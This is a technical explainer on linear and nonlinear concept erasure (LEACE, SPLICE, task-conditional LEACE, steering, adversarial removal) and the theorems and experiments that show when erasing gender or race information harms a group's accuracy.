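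The smallest move may be no better than a larger one. In the example above, both methods leave a later classifier with the same information, the first number. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves more generally that all projections that collapse the same directions lead to identical predictions if someone retrains a linear classifier after the edit, without any penalty on large weights. LEACE's smaller move then doesn't improve accuracy, but it can matter when the later parts of a model stay fixed, as they usually do in a large language model.

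Belrose and colleagues also showed that even a minimal edit can seriously damage a model. They used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. For Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the prediction loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte of text. A predictor that uses only the frequency of each word or word fragment would have a loss of 2.66. Erasing the same number of random directions raised the loss only to 0.63. Predicting text presumably depends much more on grammar than on gender, so erasing gender should do less damage, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

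Their test on BERT vectors of biographies was milder. A profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent on the erased vectors, and the RMS gap in true positive rates fell from 19.8 to 8.4 points. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1 percent, but the gap rose to 15.8 points, undoing about two-thirds of its earlier reduction. The guarantee held in both cases because the vectors were the same. The researchers report accuracy only for both genders combined.

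### Equal average scores do not give equal true positive rates

Under linear guardedness, every linear predictor has the same average output for women and men. But a true positive rate depends on the share of people who score above a threshold, and that share can differ greatly between two groups with the same average. In this invented example, the representation is a single number, and a classifier labels everyone who scores above zero as a surgeon.

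| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of four surgeons | 4, 2, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Scores of four other people | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Average of all eight scores | 0 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 50% | 100% |

The average scores for men and women are equal, so the score already guards gender perfectly. LEACE would therefore leave every score unchanged, and the 50-point gap would remain. Equalising the averages within each profession would not help either, because the averages among surgeons are also equal, at 1. No threshold solves the problem, because two of the female surgeons have the same score as the people who are not surgeons.

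*Null It Out* acknowledges this limit. Its stated aim is to make a classifier oblivious to an attribute, and it notes that obliviousness is not in general the same as equal opportunity, although the two tended to occur together in its experiments. This caveat fits INLP's mixed results across professions in Zhu and colleagues' test.

Even when an attribute is "guarded", a linear rule can predict it more accurately than a constant guess, because the theorem is about expected convex loss rather than accuracy. In the same example, guessing "woman" for every score above 1.5 and "man" otherwise is right for two women and all eight men, or 62.5 percent of the time, while a constant guess is right half the time.

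*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) therefore also defines guardedness by accuracy, which gives a guarantee about a classifier's decisions. Suppose the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier can predict the attribute with an accuracy more than ε above that of always guessing the same group. Then for any linear yes-or-no classifier, the gap between the groups in the share of "yes" answers plus the gap in the share of "no" answers is at most 4ε. This limits how differently the classifier treats the two groups overall, but it may still make more errors for one group, or make errors for both.

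### What other predictors can recover

Linear guardedness also leaves nonlinear patterns in place. For example, if women's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups average (0, 0), so a linear predictor learns nothing about gender. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for women and −1 for men, so multiplying them reveals everyone's gender.

Small neural networks can find patterns of this kind. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at guessing gender leaning fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85 percent. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors. Gonen and Goldberg had used that method to recover gender with 88.9 percent accuracy after Bolukbasi and colleagues' procedure. One failed attempt to recover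 an attribute is therefore weak evidence that it cannot be recovered.

A linear classifier with more than two classes can also recover the erased information. In the example above, it could give each of the four vectors its own label, which would reveal the person's gender. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the classes divide the space into regions that each contain only one group. They then tested this on BERT vectors of the biographies, after erasing gender with RLACE, a method related to INLP. Classifiers with four to eight labels recovered almost all of the gender information. The researchers had trained these classifiers to leak gender, so the result shows only what is possible. Ordinary classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked much less.

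Leftover information matters less for non-harm than it may seem to. A model that can still detect gender might use it to serve women worse or to correct errors it would otherwise make about them, and removing the information prevents both uses.

Researchers are also trying to erase nonlinear information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover attributes that several earlier nonlinear methods had tried to erase. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes a method that provably erases an attribute completely, including nonlinear information, under conditions on the whole population rather than on a sample. Even complete erasure would not guarantee that no group is harmed, because replacing every representation with zeros would also achieve it while removing all useful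 information.

### New texts and smaller groups

LEACE makes the group averages exactly equal on the sample used to fit it, but only approximately equal for people outside that sample. The error is larger for small groups.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes a common check uninformative. Developers often train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the erased vectors and treat a chance-level score as proof that the erasure worked. But such a classifier, fully trained with a standard loss, must score at chance on the data used to fit LEACE, so its score there is no evidence about new data. Ravfogel and colleagues left precise finite-sample bounds to future work, and in their own tests on held-out data, classifiers trained to predict gender recovered some of the information RLACE was meant to remove.

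Guardedness over a whole dataset also doesn't ensure guardedness within its parts. A set of biographies may be guarded for gender overall while a linear classifier can still predict gender from the nurses' biographies. For this reason, the INLP experiments on biographies trained each round's classifier on people from a single randomly chosen profession. *Null It Out* also assumes that new texts come from the same population as the training data, and warns that there are "no magic guarantees".

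### Steering a generative model

Engineers also edit vectors inside models that write text. In activation steering, they compare a model's internal vectors on texts that contain a concept with its vectors on texts that do not. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector s. To suppress the concept, they replace each internal vector h with

h − (h · s) s

while the model is generating. This is the formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to word vectors in 2016, with a different way of choosing the direction.

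*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proved that this kind of steering is a special case of LEACE. The two are identical when the internal vectors have mean zero and the same variance in every direction. This follows from the two-group formula, which reduces to the ordinary projection along δ when μ is zero and Σ is the identity matrix. When these conditions fail, steering still equalises the two groups' averages and so achieves linear guardedness, but it generally moves the vectors further than necessary.

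Steering therefore has the same limits as LEACE. It can equalise the average internal vectors for texts about women and texts about men, but the model's later layers are nonlinear and may still recover the difference. The proof also does not bound how much worse the model's answers can become for either group.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested for such side effects. In one experiment on Llama-2-7B, they tried to make toxic answers helpful with a stronger form of steering that replaces a concept with its opposite. Another language model rated how well the output preserved four unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics. At the higher of two reported strengths, ordinary steering lowered this rating from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10 without reducing toxicity. Their method, which also accounts for correlations between coordinates, reduced toxicity and kept the rating at 8.48.

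## Projection when the attribute and the task are correlated: SPLICE and task-conditional erasure

Linear guardedness requires every linear predictor to have the same average output for women and men. If most surgeons are men, a good detector of surgeons gives men a higher average score, which breaks this rule. LEACE therefore has to weaken the detector. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) called existing erasure methods "overzealous" because they also remove features that the task needs.

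Two newer methods are designed to limit this damage. SPLICE adds a constraint that protects the task, and task-conditional LEACE erases gender only within each profession. The proofs for both methods are exact, but they don't cover how well a model performs for any group.

### Why erasing gender can erase profession

In this invented example, half the people are surgeons and half are nurses. Men make up 80 percent of the surgeons and 20 percent of the nurses. Each person's vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and the second is 1 for men and −1 for women.

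| | Share of people | Original | LEACE | SPLICE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (0.625, 0.375) | (1, 0.6) |
| Female surgeons | 10% | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) | (1, 0.6) |
| Male nurses | 10% | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) | (−2.5, −1.5) | (−1, −0.6) |
| Female nurses | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) | (−0.625, −0.375) | (−1, −0.6) |

Setting only the second number to zero would not achieve linear guardedness, because the first number would still average 0.6 for men and −0.6 for women, so a linear predictor could guess gender from profession. LEACE also subtracts 0.6 from each man's first number and adds 0.6 to each woman's, which brings both averages to zero.

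This moves the first numbers of male surgeons and female nurses, who are 80 percent of the people, from 2 apart to 0.8 apart. Suppose that the first number also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that a classifier labels everyone above zero a surgeon. Before the edit, it correctly labels 84 percent of the surgeons of each gender. After the edit, it correctly labels 66 percent of the male surgeons and 95 percent of the female ones. Erasing gender has created a 29-point gap between them, and the classifier now correctly labels only 71 percent of all surgeons.

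Real classifiers usually start with a gap, often in favour of the more common gender, and the same shift can then narrow it. This may partly explain why LEACE reduced the gaps in Belrose and colleagues' test on biographies. But the size of the shift depends on how strongly gender and profession are associated, not on the size of the classifier's gap, so LEACE can undercorrect or overcorrect.

### SPLICE: erase one covariance and keep another

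Floris Holstege, Shauli Ravfogel and Bram Wouters proposed SPLICE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. (They later renamed it SPLINCE.) It looks for a matrix P that satisfies two constraints, where X is the vector, Z the attribute and Y the task label:

P Cov(X, Z) = 0

P Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y)

SPLICE requires a matrix to ensure linear guardedness and preserve the covariance between every coordinate and the task label. Among all matrices that satisfy both constraints, it uses the one that moves the vectors by the smallest average squared distance, and the paper proves that this solution is unique.

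For two groups and two professions, the solution has a short form. Let δ be the difference between the average vectors of men and women, and γ the difference between those of surgeons and nurses. As before, μ is the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, assumed invertible. Then

r(x) = x − δ · [mᵀ(x − μ)] / [mᵀδ]

where m = Σ⁻¹(δ − λγ) and λ = (δᵀΣ⁻¹γ) / (γᵀΣ⁻¹γ)

Setting λ to zero gives LEACE. Both methods move every vector along δ, but by different distances. SPLICE's λ makes mᵀγ equal to zero, so the edit leaves the difference between the average surgeon and the average nurse unchanged. In the example, δ = (1.2, 2) and γ = (2, 1.2). The first number for the average surgeon is 1 before the edit, 0.64 after LEACE and 1 after SPLICE.

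SPLICE has no solution if δ and γ lie along the same line, because one constraint would then delete what the other protects. When they lie nearly along the same line, a solution exists but stretches some vectors a great deal. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, put a lower limit on this stretching. Let u and v be directions of length 1, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. A linear map that keeps u unchanged and deletes v must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

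1 / √(1 − ρ²)

The part of u at right angles to v is u − ρv, which has length √(1 − ρ²). The map sends v to zero and leaves u unchanged, so it turns this shorter vector into u, which has length 1. This stretches it by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and about 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. Noise along u − ρv grows by the same factor.

An ordinary projection avoids the stretching but removes part of u, leaving only 1 − ρ² of its squared length, or 19 percent at ρ = 0.9. If u and v point in exactly opposite directions, no linear edit can delete one and keep the other. Samanta and colleagues tested this case in 30 small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. LEACE made one feature undetectable from the network's output but raised the error in reconstructing the other from 0.020 to 0.044.

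### Why the extra constraint may change nothing

The theorem that limits the value of LEACE's smaller change to the representations also applies to SPLICE. If someone refits a linear classifier without a penalty on large weights, projections that remove the same directions give identical predictions.

To prove this, let P and Q be two such projections. For any vector x, the difference between x and Qx lies in the directions that Q removes. P removes the same directions, so Px = P(Qx). Any linear score computed from Px is therefore also a linear score of Qx, with different weights, and the same argument holds with P and Q swapped. The two refitted classifiers are fitted over the same set of scores, so they make the same predictions.

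In the table, SPLICE's first number is always LEACE's divided by 0.64, and its second number is always 0.6 times its first. A linear classifier can undo this rescaling by changing its weights. SPLICE preserves the covariance with profession exactly, but it increases the noise along with the signal, so the classifier that labels everyone above zero a surgeon again recognises 66 percent of the male surgeons and 95 percent of the female ones. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters acknowledge that preserving the covariance does not guarantee anything about the loss.

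The constraint can help in two situations. If training penalises large weights, SPLICE has an advantage because a classifier can use a direction with smaller weights when the classes lie further apart along it. If the later parts of a model stay fixed, they cannot adjust to rescaled vectors, so it helps to keep the task signal at its original strength and in its original direction.

The SPLICE paper reports experiments on biographies, toxicity detection and Llama models. For the classification tasks, it reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of attribute and task label the classifier handles worst. This measure reveals failures that an average would hide, but a higher value does not show that no group was harmed, because the group with the lowest accuracy can change and other groups can lose accuracy.

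The experiments on Llama models used two coefficients. One measures how strongly the model's preference for "he" or "she" follows stereotypes, and the other measures how strongly it follows factual gender, as in a word like "grandmother". An ideal edit would bring the first coefficient to zero and leave the second unchanged. SPLICE should be most useful for this kind of task, since the rest of the model stays fixed. The published version of *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* reports that SPLICE outperformed other erasure methods on the biographies and on WinoBias, which tests whether models rely on occupational stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to. These results are averages over particular datasets, and the theorems do not imply that they will hold on others.

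### Gender cannot be guarded both overall and within professions

In the LEACE and SPLICE columns of the table, gender is linearly guarded over the whole population, but anyone who knows that a person is a surgeon can read their gender from the first number. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He and colleagues prove that when the task and the attribute are associated, no edit can guard the attribute both overall and within each task class without losing the linear task signal.

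Take any linear score. Suppose that it guards gender within each profession, so that male and female surgeons have the same average score g₁, and male and female nurses have the same average score g₀. The average over all men is then

g₀ + Pr(surgeon | man) · (g₁ − g₀)

The average over all women has the same form, with Pr(surgeon | woman). Subtracting one from the other gives

[Pr(surgeon | man) − Pr(surgeon | woman)] · (g₁ − g₀)

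Guarding gender overall requires this difference to be zero. If men and women are surgeons at different rates, the first factor is not zero, so g₁ must equal g₀. The score then has the same average for surgeons and nurses and therefore carries no linear information about profession.

SPLICE is designed to keep the linear task signal while removing linear information about gender overall, so under any such association it must leave linear information about gender within at least one profession. More thorough erasure does not solve this problem. He and colleagues prove a second version of the result for vectors that are fully independent of the attribute. If a score computed from such a vector is also independent of the attribute within each task class, it contains no information about the task.

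A developer must therefore choose one kind of guardedness. Guarding gender within professions is better for equalizing true positive rates, because those rates compare men and women who do the same job. It also allows a classifier to reflect that more men than women are surgeons. Some developers may not want that, for instance if they think the imbalance results from discrimination.

### Task-conditional LEACE

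He and colleagues' own method, task-conditional LEACE, gives up guardedness over the whole population. It works in three steps:

1. Within each task class, measure the covariance between the vectors and the attribute. For surgeons this gives the direction that separates men from women, and for nurses another such direction.
2. Remove both directions in the same way that LEACE removes one, using whitening to move the vectors as little as possible.
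3. Apply the resulting map to every new vector.

Fitting the map requires labels for both the task and the attribute, but applying it requires neither. The map guarantees that, on the fitting data, every linear score has the same average for both groups within each task class.

In the last column of the table, all surgeons have the same vector, and so do all nurses. The first number has not changed, so the classifier from the example still recognises 84 percent of both male and female surgeons. This edit harms nobody, but the case was easy because gender and profession had separate coordinates. If the directions that separate men from women within professions overlap with the one that separates surgeons from nurses, removing them lowers accuracy. As with LEACE, equal average scores do not ensure equal true positive rates.

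He and colleagues tested the method on images, with the aim of protecting privacy. They imagine a hospital that shares vectors made from chest radiographs so that others can learn to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The vectors should not reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, which is used to treat the condition. In 19,237 radiographs from a New Zealand hospital, 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of those without.

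The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for linear classifiers that the researchers trained again after each edit:

| AUROC for detecting pneumothorax | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
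| Patients without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Patients with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Difference between the last two rows | 0.063 | −0.194 | 0.033 |

Both of the last two patient groups are compared with images that show neither a pneumothorax nor a tube. LEACE reversed the gap and tripled its size, much as in the surgeon example. Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three-quarters of LEACE's overall loss and left about as much information about tubes within each diagnosis as LEACE did. SPLICE would not have helped, because its results for refitted linear classifiers differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009.

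However, task-conditional LEACE also fails the non-harm criterion. It roughly halved the gap, but detection became worse for both groups. Some of the loss for patients with a tube may be desirable, because a tube is a known shortcut that lets a classifier recognise the treatment instead of the disease. The loss for patients without a tube is harder to justify, because they were already the worse-off group and their pneumothorax may still be untreated.

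Small neural networks lost much less than linear classifiers. Their overall AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.897 after LEACE and to 0.903 after task-conditional LEACE. They could still detect tubes within each diagnosis after either edit. One weakness in the evidence about groups is that very few patients had a tube but no pneumothorax, so each round of the experiment had only about 100 such images for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions.

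A second test used photographs of celebrities and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the information to erase. Most pairs were only weakly associated. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, task-conditional LEACE removed about two-thirds of LEACE's loss in comparisons across groups. In the most weakly associated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the statistical test the researchers had fixed in advance.

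Their most useful result for a developer may be a way to estimate LEACE's cost before applying it. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and that the two task classes are Δ standard deviations apart within each group. Let β be the difference between the two groups in how common the positive class is, here assumed to be positive. After LEACE, the AUROC for pairs that fit the association, such as a male surgeon and a female nurse, should be

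Φ((1 − β)Δ / √2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For pairs that go against the association, 1 + β replaces 1 − β. With the surgeons and nurses, β is 0.6 and Δ is 2, so the first figure falls from 0.92 to 0.71, while the second rises to 0.99.

On the photographs, the predicted loss in comparisons across groups differed from the measured loss by about 0.003 on average. On the radiographs, the method predicted a loss of 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128. These estimates depend on the shape of the data, so a developer can use them to identify likely harm but not to rule it out.

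All of these experiments used images. The incompatibility proof applies equally to text, but the size of the losses may not carry over.

### How much information complete erasure must remove

Complete erasure means that the edited vector R is statistically independent of the attribute, so that no predictor, linear or not, can recover it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on how much information about the original vector can survive:

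I(R; X) ≤ H(X | Z)

I(R; X) is the mutual information between the edited and original vectors, in bits. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the original vector that remains once the attribute is known.

The proof uses an identity that holds for any three variables:

I(R; X) = I(R; Z) + I(R; X | Z) − I(R; Z | X)

Complete erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is zero because the edit uses only the vector, not the attribute. That leaves I(R; X | Z), which is at most H(X | Z).

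The paper assumes that there are finitely many possible vectors, more than there are groups, and that no vector occurs in two groups. The last assumption means that the group can always be determined from the vector, so complete erasure must remove at least H(Z) bits, the entropy of the group label. For two groups of equal size, that is one bit. Losing one bit can matter even in a vector of several hundred numbers, because a yes-or-no profession label also contains at most one bit.

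In the example of the surgeons and nurses, the four original vectors satisfy all the assumptions, and H(X | Z) is 0.72 bits. For groups whose distributions match after relabelling, the paper constructs "perfect erasure functions" that reach the bound by merging vectors that are equally common in their groups. Male surgeons are 80 percent of men, and female nurses are 80 percent of women, so the function gives them the same code. Female surgeons and male nurses share the other code. The codes contain no information about gender and retain as much information about the original vectors as the bound allows. But half of the people with each code are surgeons, so all the information about profession is lost.

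Another edit reaches the same bound but keeps some information about profession. It codes every female surgeon as "surgeon" and every male nurse as "nurse". It codes male surgeons and female nurses by profession a quarter of the time, at random, and as "unclear" otherwise. Each code is then equally common among men and women, and 0.72 bits about the original vectors survive. A classifier can get 70 percent of professions right from these codes. The bound measures all information, whether or not the task needs it, so it does not distinguish between the two edits.

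The same problem affects a newer theorem. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* proves that, among deterministic edits, an edited vector retains as much information as possible if it meets two conditions: it is independent of the attribute, and the original vector can be reconstructed exactly from the edited vector and the attribute together. The code that merges male surgeons with female nurses meets both conditions. A person's code and gender together determine the original vector, but a classifier given only the code can predict profession no better than chance.

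*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* tested its method by removing gender from word vectors and religion from vectors of online comments. The method erased more than other nonlinear methods and kept a similar amount of useful information. However, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples, so the exact guarantee did not apply to these tests.

How much useful information erasure removes in practice also depends on the model that produced the vectors. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* measured this loss as its method gradually erased an attribute. The loss was smaller for more capable models, whose representations keep different attributes more separate.

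## Adversarial removal of group information

LEACE and SPLICE block only linear classifiers, whereas adversarial removal aims to block all classifiers. Engineers train the model that produces the vectors against a second network that predicts the attribute from them. Under ideal conditions, the vectors would become independent of the attribute. Training falls short of this in practice, and a proved bound shows that full independence can make the model worse for at least one group.

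### The training game

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used a standard version with three networks. An encoder turns each text into a vector, a task classifier predicts the task label from the vector, and an adversary predicts the protected attribute from the same vector. Training repeats four steps:

1. The encoder produces vectors for a batch of texts.
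2. The task classifier and the adversary each make their predictions.
3. The training procedure adjusts the task classifier and the adversary so that each makes smaller errors.
4. It adjusts the encoder so that the task classifier's errors shrink and the adversary's errors grow.

Afterwards, engineers discard the adversary and keep the other two networks. The objective is

min over encoder and task classifier, max over adversary: L(task) − λ · L(adversary)

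where L is the loss of each prediction. The weight λ sets how much the adversary's loss counts. At λ = 0 the encoder serves only the task, and a larger λ makes it give up more task information in order to hide the attribute. If λ is too large, the encoder may learn nothing useful. In one of Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, λ = 5 reduced the task classifier to random guessing.

### What an ideal result would guarantee

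Suppose that data are unlimited and that the adversary is always the best possible predictor for the current encoder. If the loss is log loss, measured in bits, the adversary's loss is then H(Z) − I(R; Z), where Z is the attribute and R the vector. H(Z) is fixed, so the encoder minimises

L(task) + λ · I(R; Z)

In the ideal game, λ is therefore the penalty for each bit of information the encoder keeps about the group. The encoder may still keep some if it helps the task enough.

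If I(R; Z) does reach zero, every later classifier gives each answer equally often in both groups, a property called demographic parity. The classifier's performance can still differ between the groups. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are surgeons, and the vector is a single number. It is 1 for male surgeons and for women who are not surgeons, and 0 for everyone else. The number contains no information about gender, yet a classifier that predicts "surgeon" exactly when the number is 1 is right about every man and wrong about every woman.

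Real training also differs from the ideal game. Both networks learn from a finite sample. The adversary has a limited size, so it can miss patterns that another network would find. It also learns in small steps while the encoder keeps changing, so it may fail only because it has not yet adapted to the current encoder.

### Fresh classifiers still recover the attribute

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether group information is gone when an adversary fails to predict it. They trained some encoders on Twitter messages to predict whether a message was positive or negative, and others to predict whether it mentioned another user. They labeled messages as positive or negative by their emojis, which they then deleted from the text. The attributes they tried to remove were the writer's race (inferred largely from dialect), gender and age (under 35 or not). Each training set had at least 160,000 messages,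 balanced so that random guessing would be right half the time.

After training, they froze each encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to predict the attribute from the encoder's vectors. The original adversaries' accuracy had fallen to about 50 percent.

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy without → with adversary | New classifier's accuracy without → with adversary |
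|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 → 64.7 | 64.5 → 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 81.2 → 81.5 | 71.5 → 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 77.5 → 75.6 | 60.1 → 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 74.7 → 72.5 | 59.4 → 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but the new classifiers still beat chance in every case. On messages the encoder had never seen, their accuracy for sentiment and race rose from 56.0 to 59.7 percent. New classifiers also recovered the attributes from the encoder's own training messages, with 58 to 64 percent accuracy, so overfitting does not explain the failure. Rare words may be part of the explanation. Messages that the new classifiers consistently matched to their authors' race contained rarer words, and training may have adjusted the representations of those words too seldom to hide the author's race.

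Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Using five adversaries at once reduced the leak for sentiment and race to 54.8 percent, but with ten the encoder could not learn the task. The researchers also built a less balanced dataset, in which 80 percent of the messages with one sentiment came from one racial group and 80 percent of the messages with the other sentiment came from the other group. On this dataset, one adversary left a leak of 60.6 percent, and every larger adversary they tried left a larger leak.

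After this result, many researchers settled for blocking linear classifiers, according to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Others dropped adversarial training but still tried to remove nonlinear information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, for example, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) learn a projection that makes the groups' distributions of vectors match.

The problem persists in larger models. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital stays while an adversary predicted the patient's recorded race from the model's internal vector for the last token of the prompt. With five equally common categories, chance was 20 percent. A new linear classifier was right 23.0 percent of the time when the model was trained without the adversary. With the adversary, the classifier's accuracy fell to 20.3 percent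 after 1,200 training steps, which is indistinguishable from chance, but rose to 22.7 percent after 2,000 steps.

That success was also limited to the vector the adversary received as input. When Liu and colleagues averaged the vectors for the whole prompt, a linear classifier still identified race about 32 percent of the time. Training an adversary on that average lowered this only to 30.8 percent. Increasing the adversarial pressure by raising λ from 0.02 to 0.5 did not reduce the leak after 2,000 steps, and it roughly halved the summaries' overlap with those written by clinicians.

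The evidence that removal succeeded for the last vector is modest, because that vector revealed little about group to begin with and each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The leak from the averaged vector is much too large to be due to chance.

### How much a leak allows

In *Provably Fair Representations*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) proved guarantees that cover every decision anyone could make from a representation. In their example, a credit bureau cleans its data before a bank uses it, and a regulator wants assurance that holds whatever the bank does.

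Their first theorem concerns the difference between the groups' shares of "yes" decisions. Take any decision based on the cleaned data, and treat each "yes" as a guess that the person is a man and each "no" as a guess that the person is a woman. If men receive "yes" more often than women by a difference D, the average of the two groups' error rates for this guess is (1 − D)/2. No guess can have a lower average error than the best possible one, e*, so

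D ≤ 1 − 2e*

The theorem implies that if the best guess of group membership has an average error of 45 percent, no decision can favour one group by more than 10 points. Elazar and Goldberg's new classifier for mentions and race was right only 63.1 percent of the time on balanced data, but a decision that copied its guesses would give one group "yes" 26 points more often than the other.

A second version of the theorem uses H(Z | R), the uncertainty about the group that remains once the vector is known. For two groups of equal size, this is at most one bit. If it is 0.99 bits, the theorem still allows a difference of about 12 points, so removing almost all of the information does not guarantee nearly equal decisions.

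A third theorem bounds the ratio of the two groups' "yes" rates, which matters for the "80 percent rule" that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates. Let η be the highest probability, given any vector, that a person belongs to the favoured group. For groups of equal size, the other group's "yes" rate is at least (1 − η)/η of the favoured group's rate. At η = 0.55, the ratio is at least about 82 percent. A few revealing vectors can weaken this guarantee by raising η, even if the rest reveal nothing about group membership.

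All three theorems concern how often each group receives a "yes", regardless of whether the decisions are correct. McNamara and colleagues bound the loss of usefulness separately. Let d(x, f(x)) be the distance between a person's original data x and the cleaned data f(x). Suppose that a decision rule is smooth, meaning that its probability of "yes" changes by no more than the distance between two inputs. If the rule is applied to the cleaned data, then

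new risk ≤ old risk + average of d(x, f(x))

where risk is the average distance between the rule's probability of "yes" and the true probability. This is a comparison with a baseline, but an average one. If the average risk rises by two points, a group that makes up a tenth of the population could bear the whole increase, a rise of 20 points for its members.

The proof applies to each person separately, so averaging over a group's members shows that the group's risk rises by at most the average distance that cleaning moves their data. A regulator could use this bound to cap the harm to each group. The bound guarantees no harm only for a group whose data does not change at all, and it does not cover rules with a sharp threshold, because they are not smooth.

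The guarantees also depend on quantities for the whole population, such as e*, which a developer can only estimate. If the estimate comes from one trained classifier, a better classifier may recover more group information, as in Elazar and Goldberg's tests. McNamara and colleagues left guarantees for finite samples to future work.

### Why perfect removal can raise error rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that completely removing group information forces prediction errors whenever the groups' base rates differ. The base rates, b₁ and b₂, are the shares of each group's members whose true label is "yes". If predictions are independent of group, both groups have the same share of "yes" predictions, q.

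A group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and q. If 60 percent of a group's true labels are "yes" and the model predicts "yes" for 45 percent, at least 15 percent of the predictions must be wrong. Adding the two groups' error rates gives

error₁ + error₂ ≥ |b₁ − q| + |b₂ − q| ≥ |b₁ − b₂|

The last step holds because the distance from b₁ to b₂ cannot exceed the distance from b₁ to q plus the distance from q to b₂. The bound applies to every method, adversarial or not, that makes predictions independent of group.

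Suppose that a classifier flags urgent messages to a helpline. Of the messages from group A, 60 percent are urgent, compared with 30 percent from group B, and the baseline classifier is wrong about 10 percent of the messages from each group. An adversarially trained replacement flags the same share of messages from both groups. These are the lowest error rates it could have:

| Share flagged in both groups | Lowest possible error, A | Lowest possible error, B |
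|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% |

After perfect removal, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 30 percent, but under the baseline they sum to only 20 percent. Removal must therefore raise at least one group's error rate, and at least one group will have an error rate of 15 percent or more. More generally, perfect removal must harm at least one group whenever the baseline's two error rates sum to less than the difference in base rates.

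Removing only part of the group information weakens the bound. If the two groups' shares of "yes" predictions differ by D, their error rates must sum to at least |b₁ − b₂| − D. For the helpline, harm is certain once D falls below 10 points.

The theorem does not make harm inevitable. The bound is zero if the base rates are equal, and if the baseline model is poor, there is room for both groups to improve. The theorem also applies only to equalizing the groups' shares of "yes" predictions, and a developer may be able to narrow a gap in accuracy without doing that.

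Whether a higher error rate counts as harm also depends on the labels. If they record past decisions that discriminated against group B, a model whose predictions differ from them may treat B better. McNamara and colleagues note that measures ignoring those decisions may then be more suitable. This objection matters for hiring records but much less for urgent messages, where a missed message leaves someone waiting for help.

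Zhao and Gordon used US census records from 1994 to test adversarial training on predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. They report the sum of the two genders' error rates and the difference between them. Together with the overall error rate, these determine the error rate for each gender. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Weight on the adversary | Men's error | Women's error | Error gap | Difference in "yes" predictions |
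|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 19.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 19.7 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 19.6 | 9.0 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 23.6 | 12.4 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

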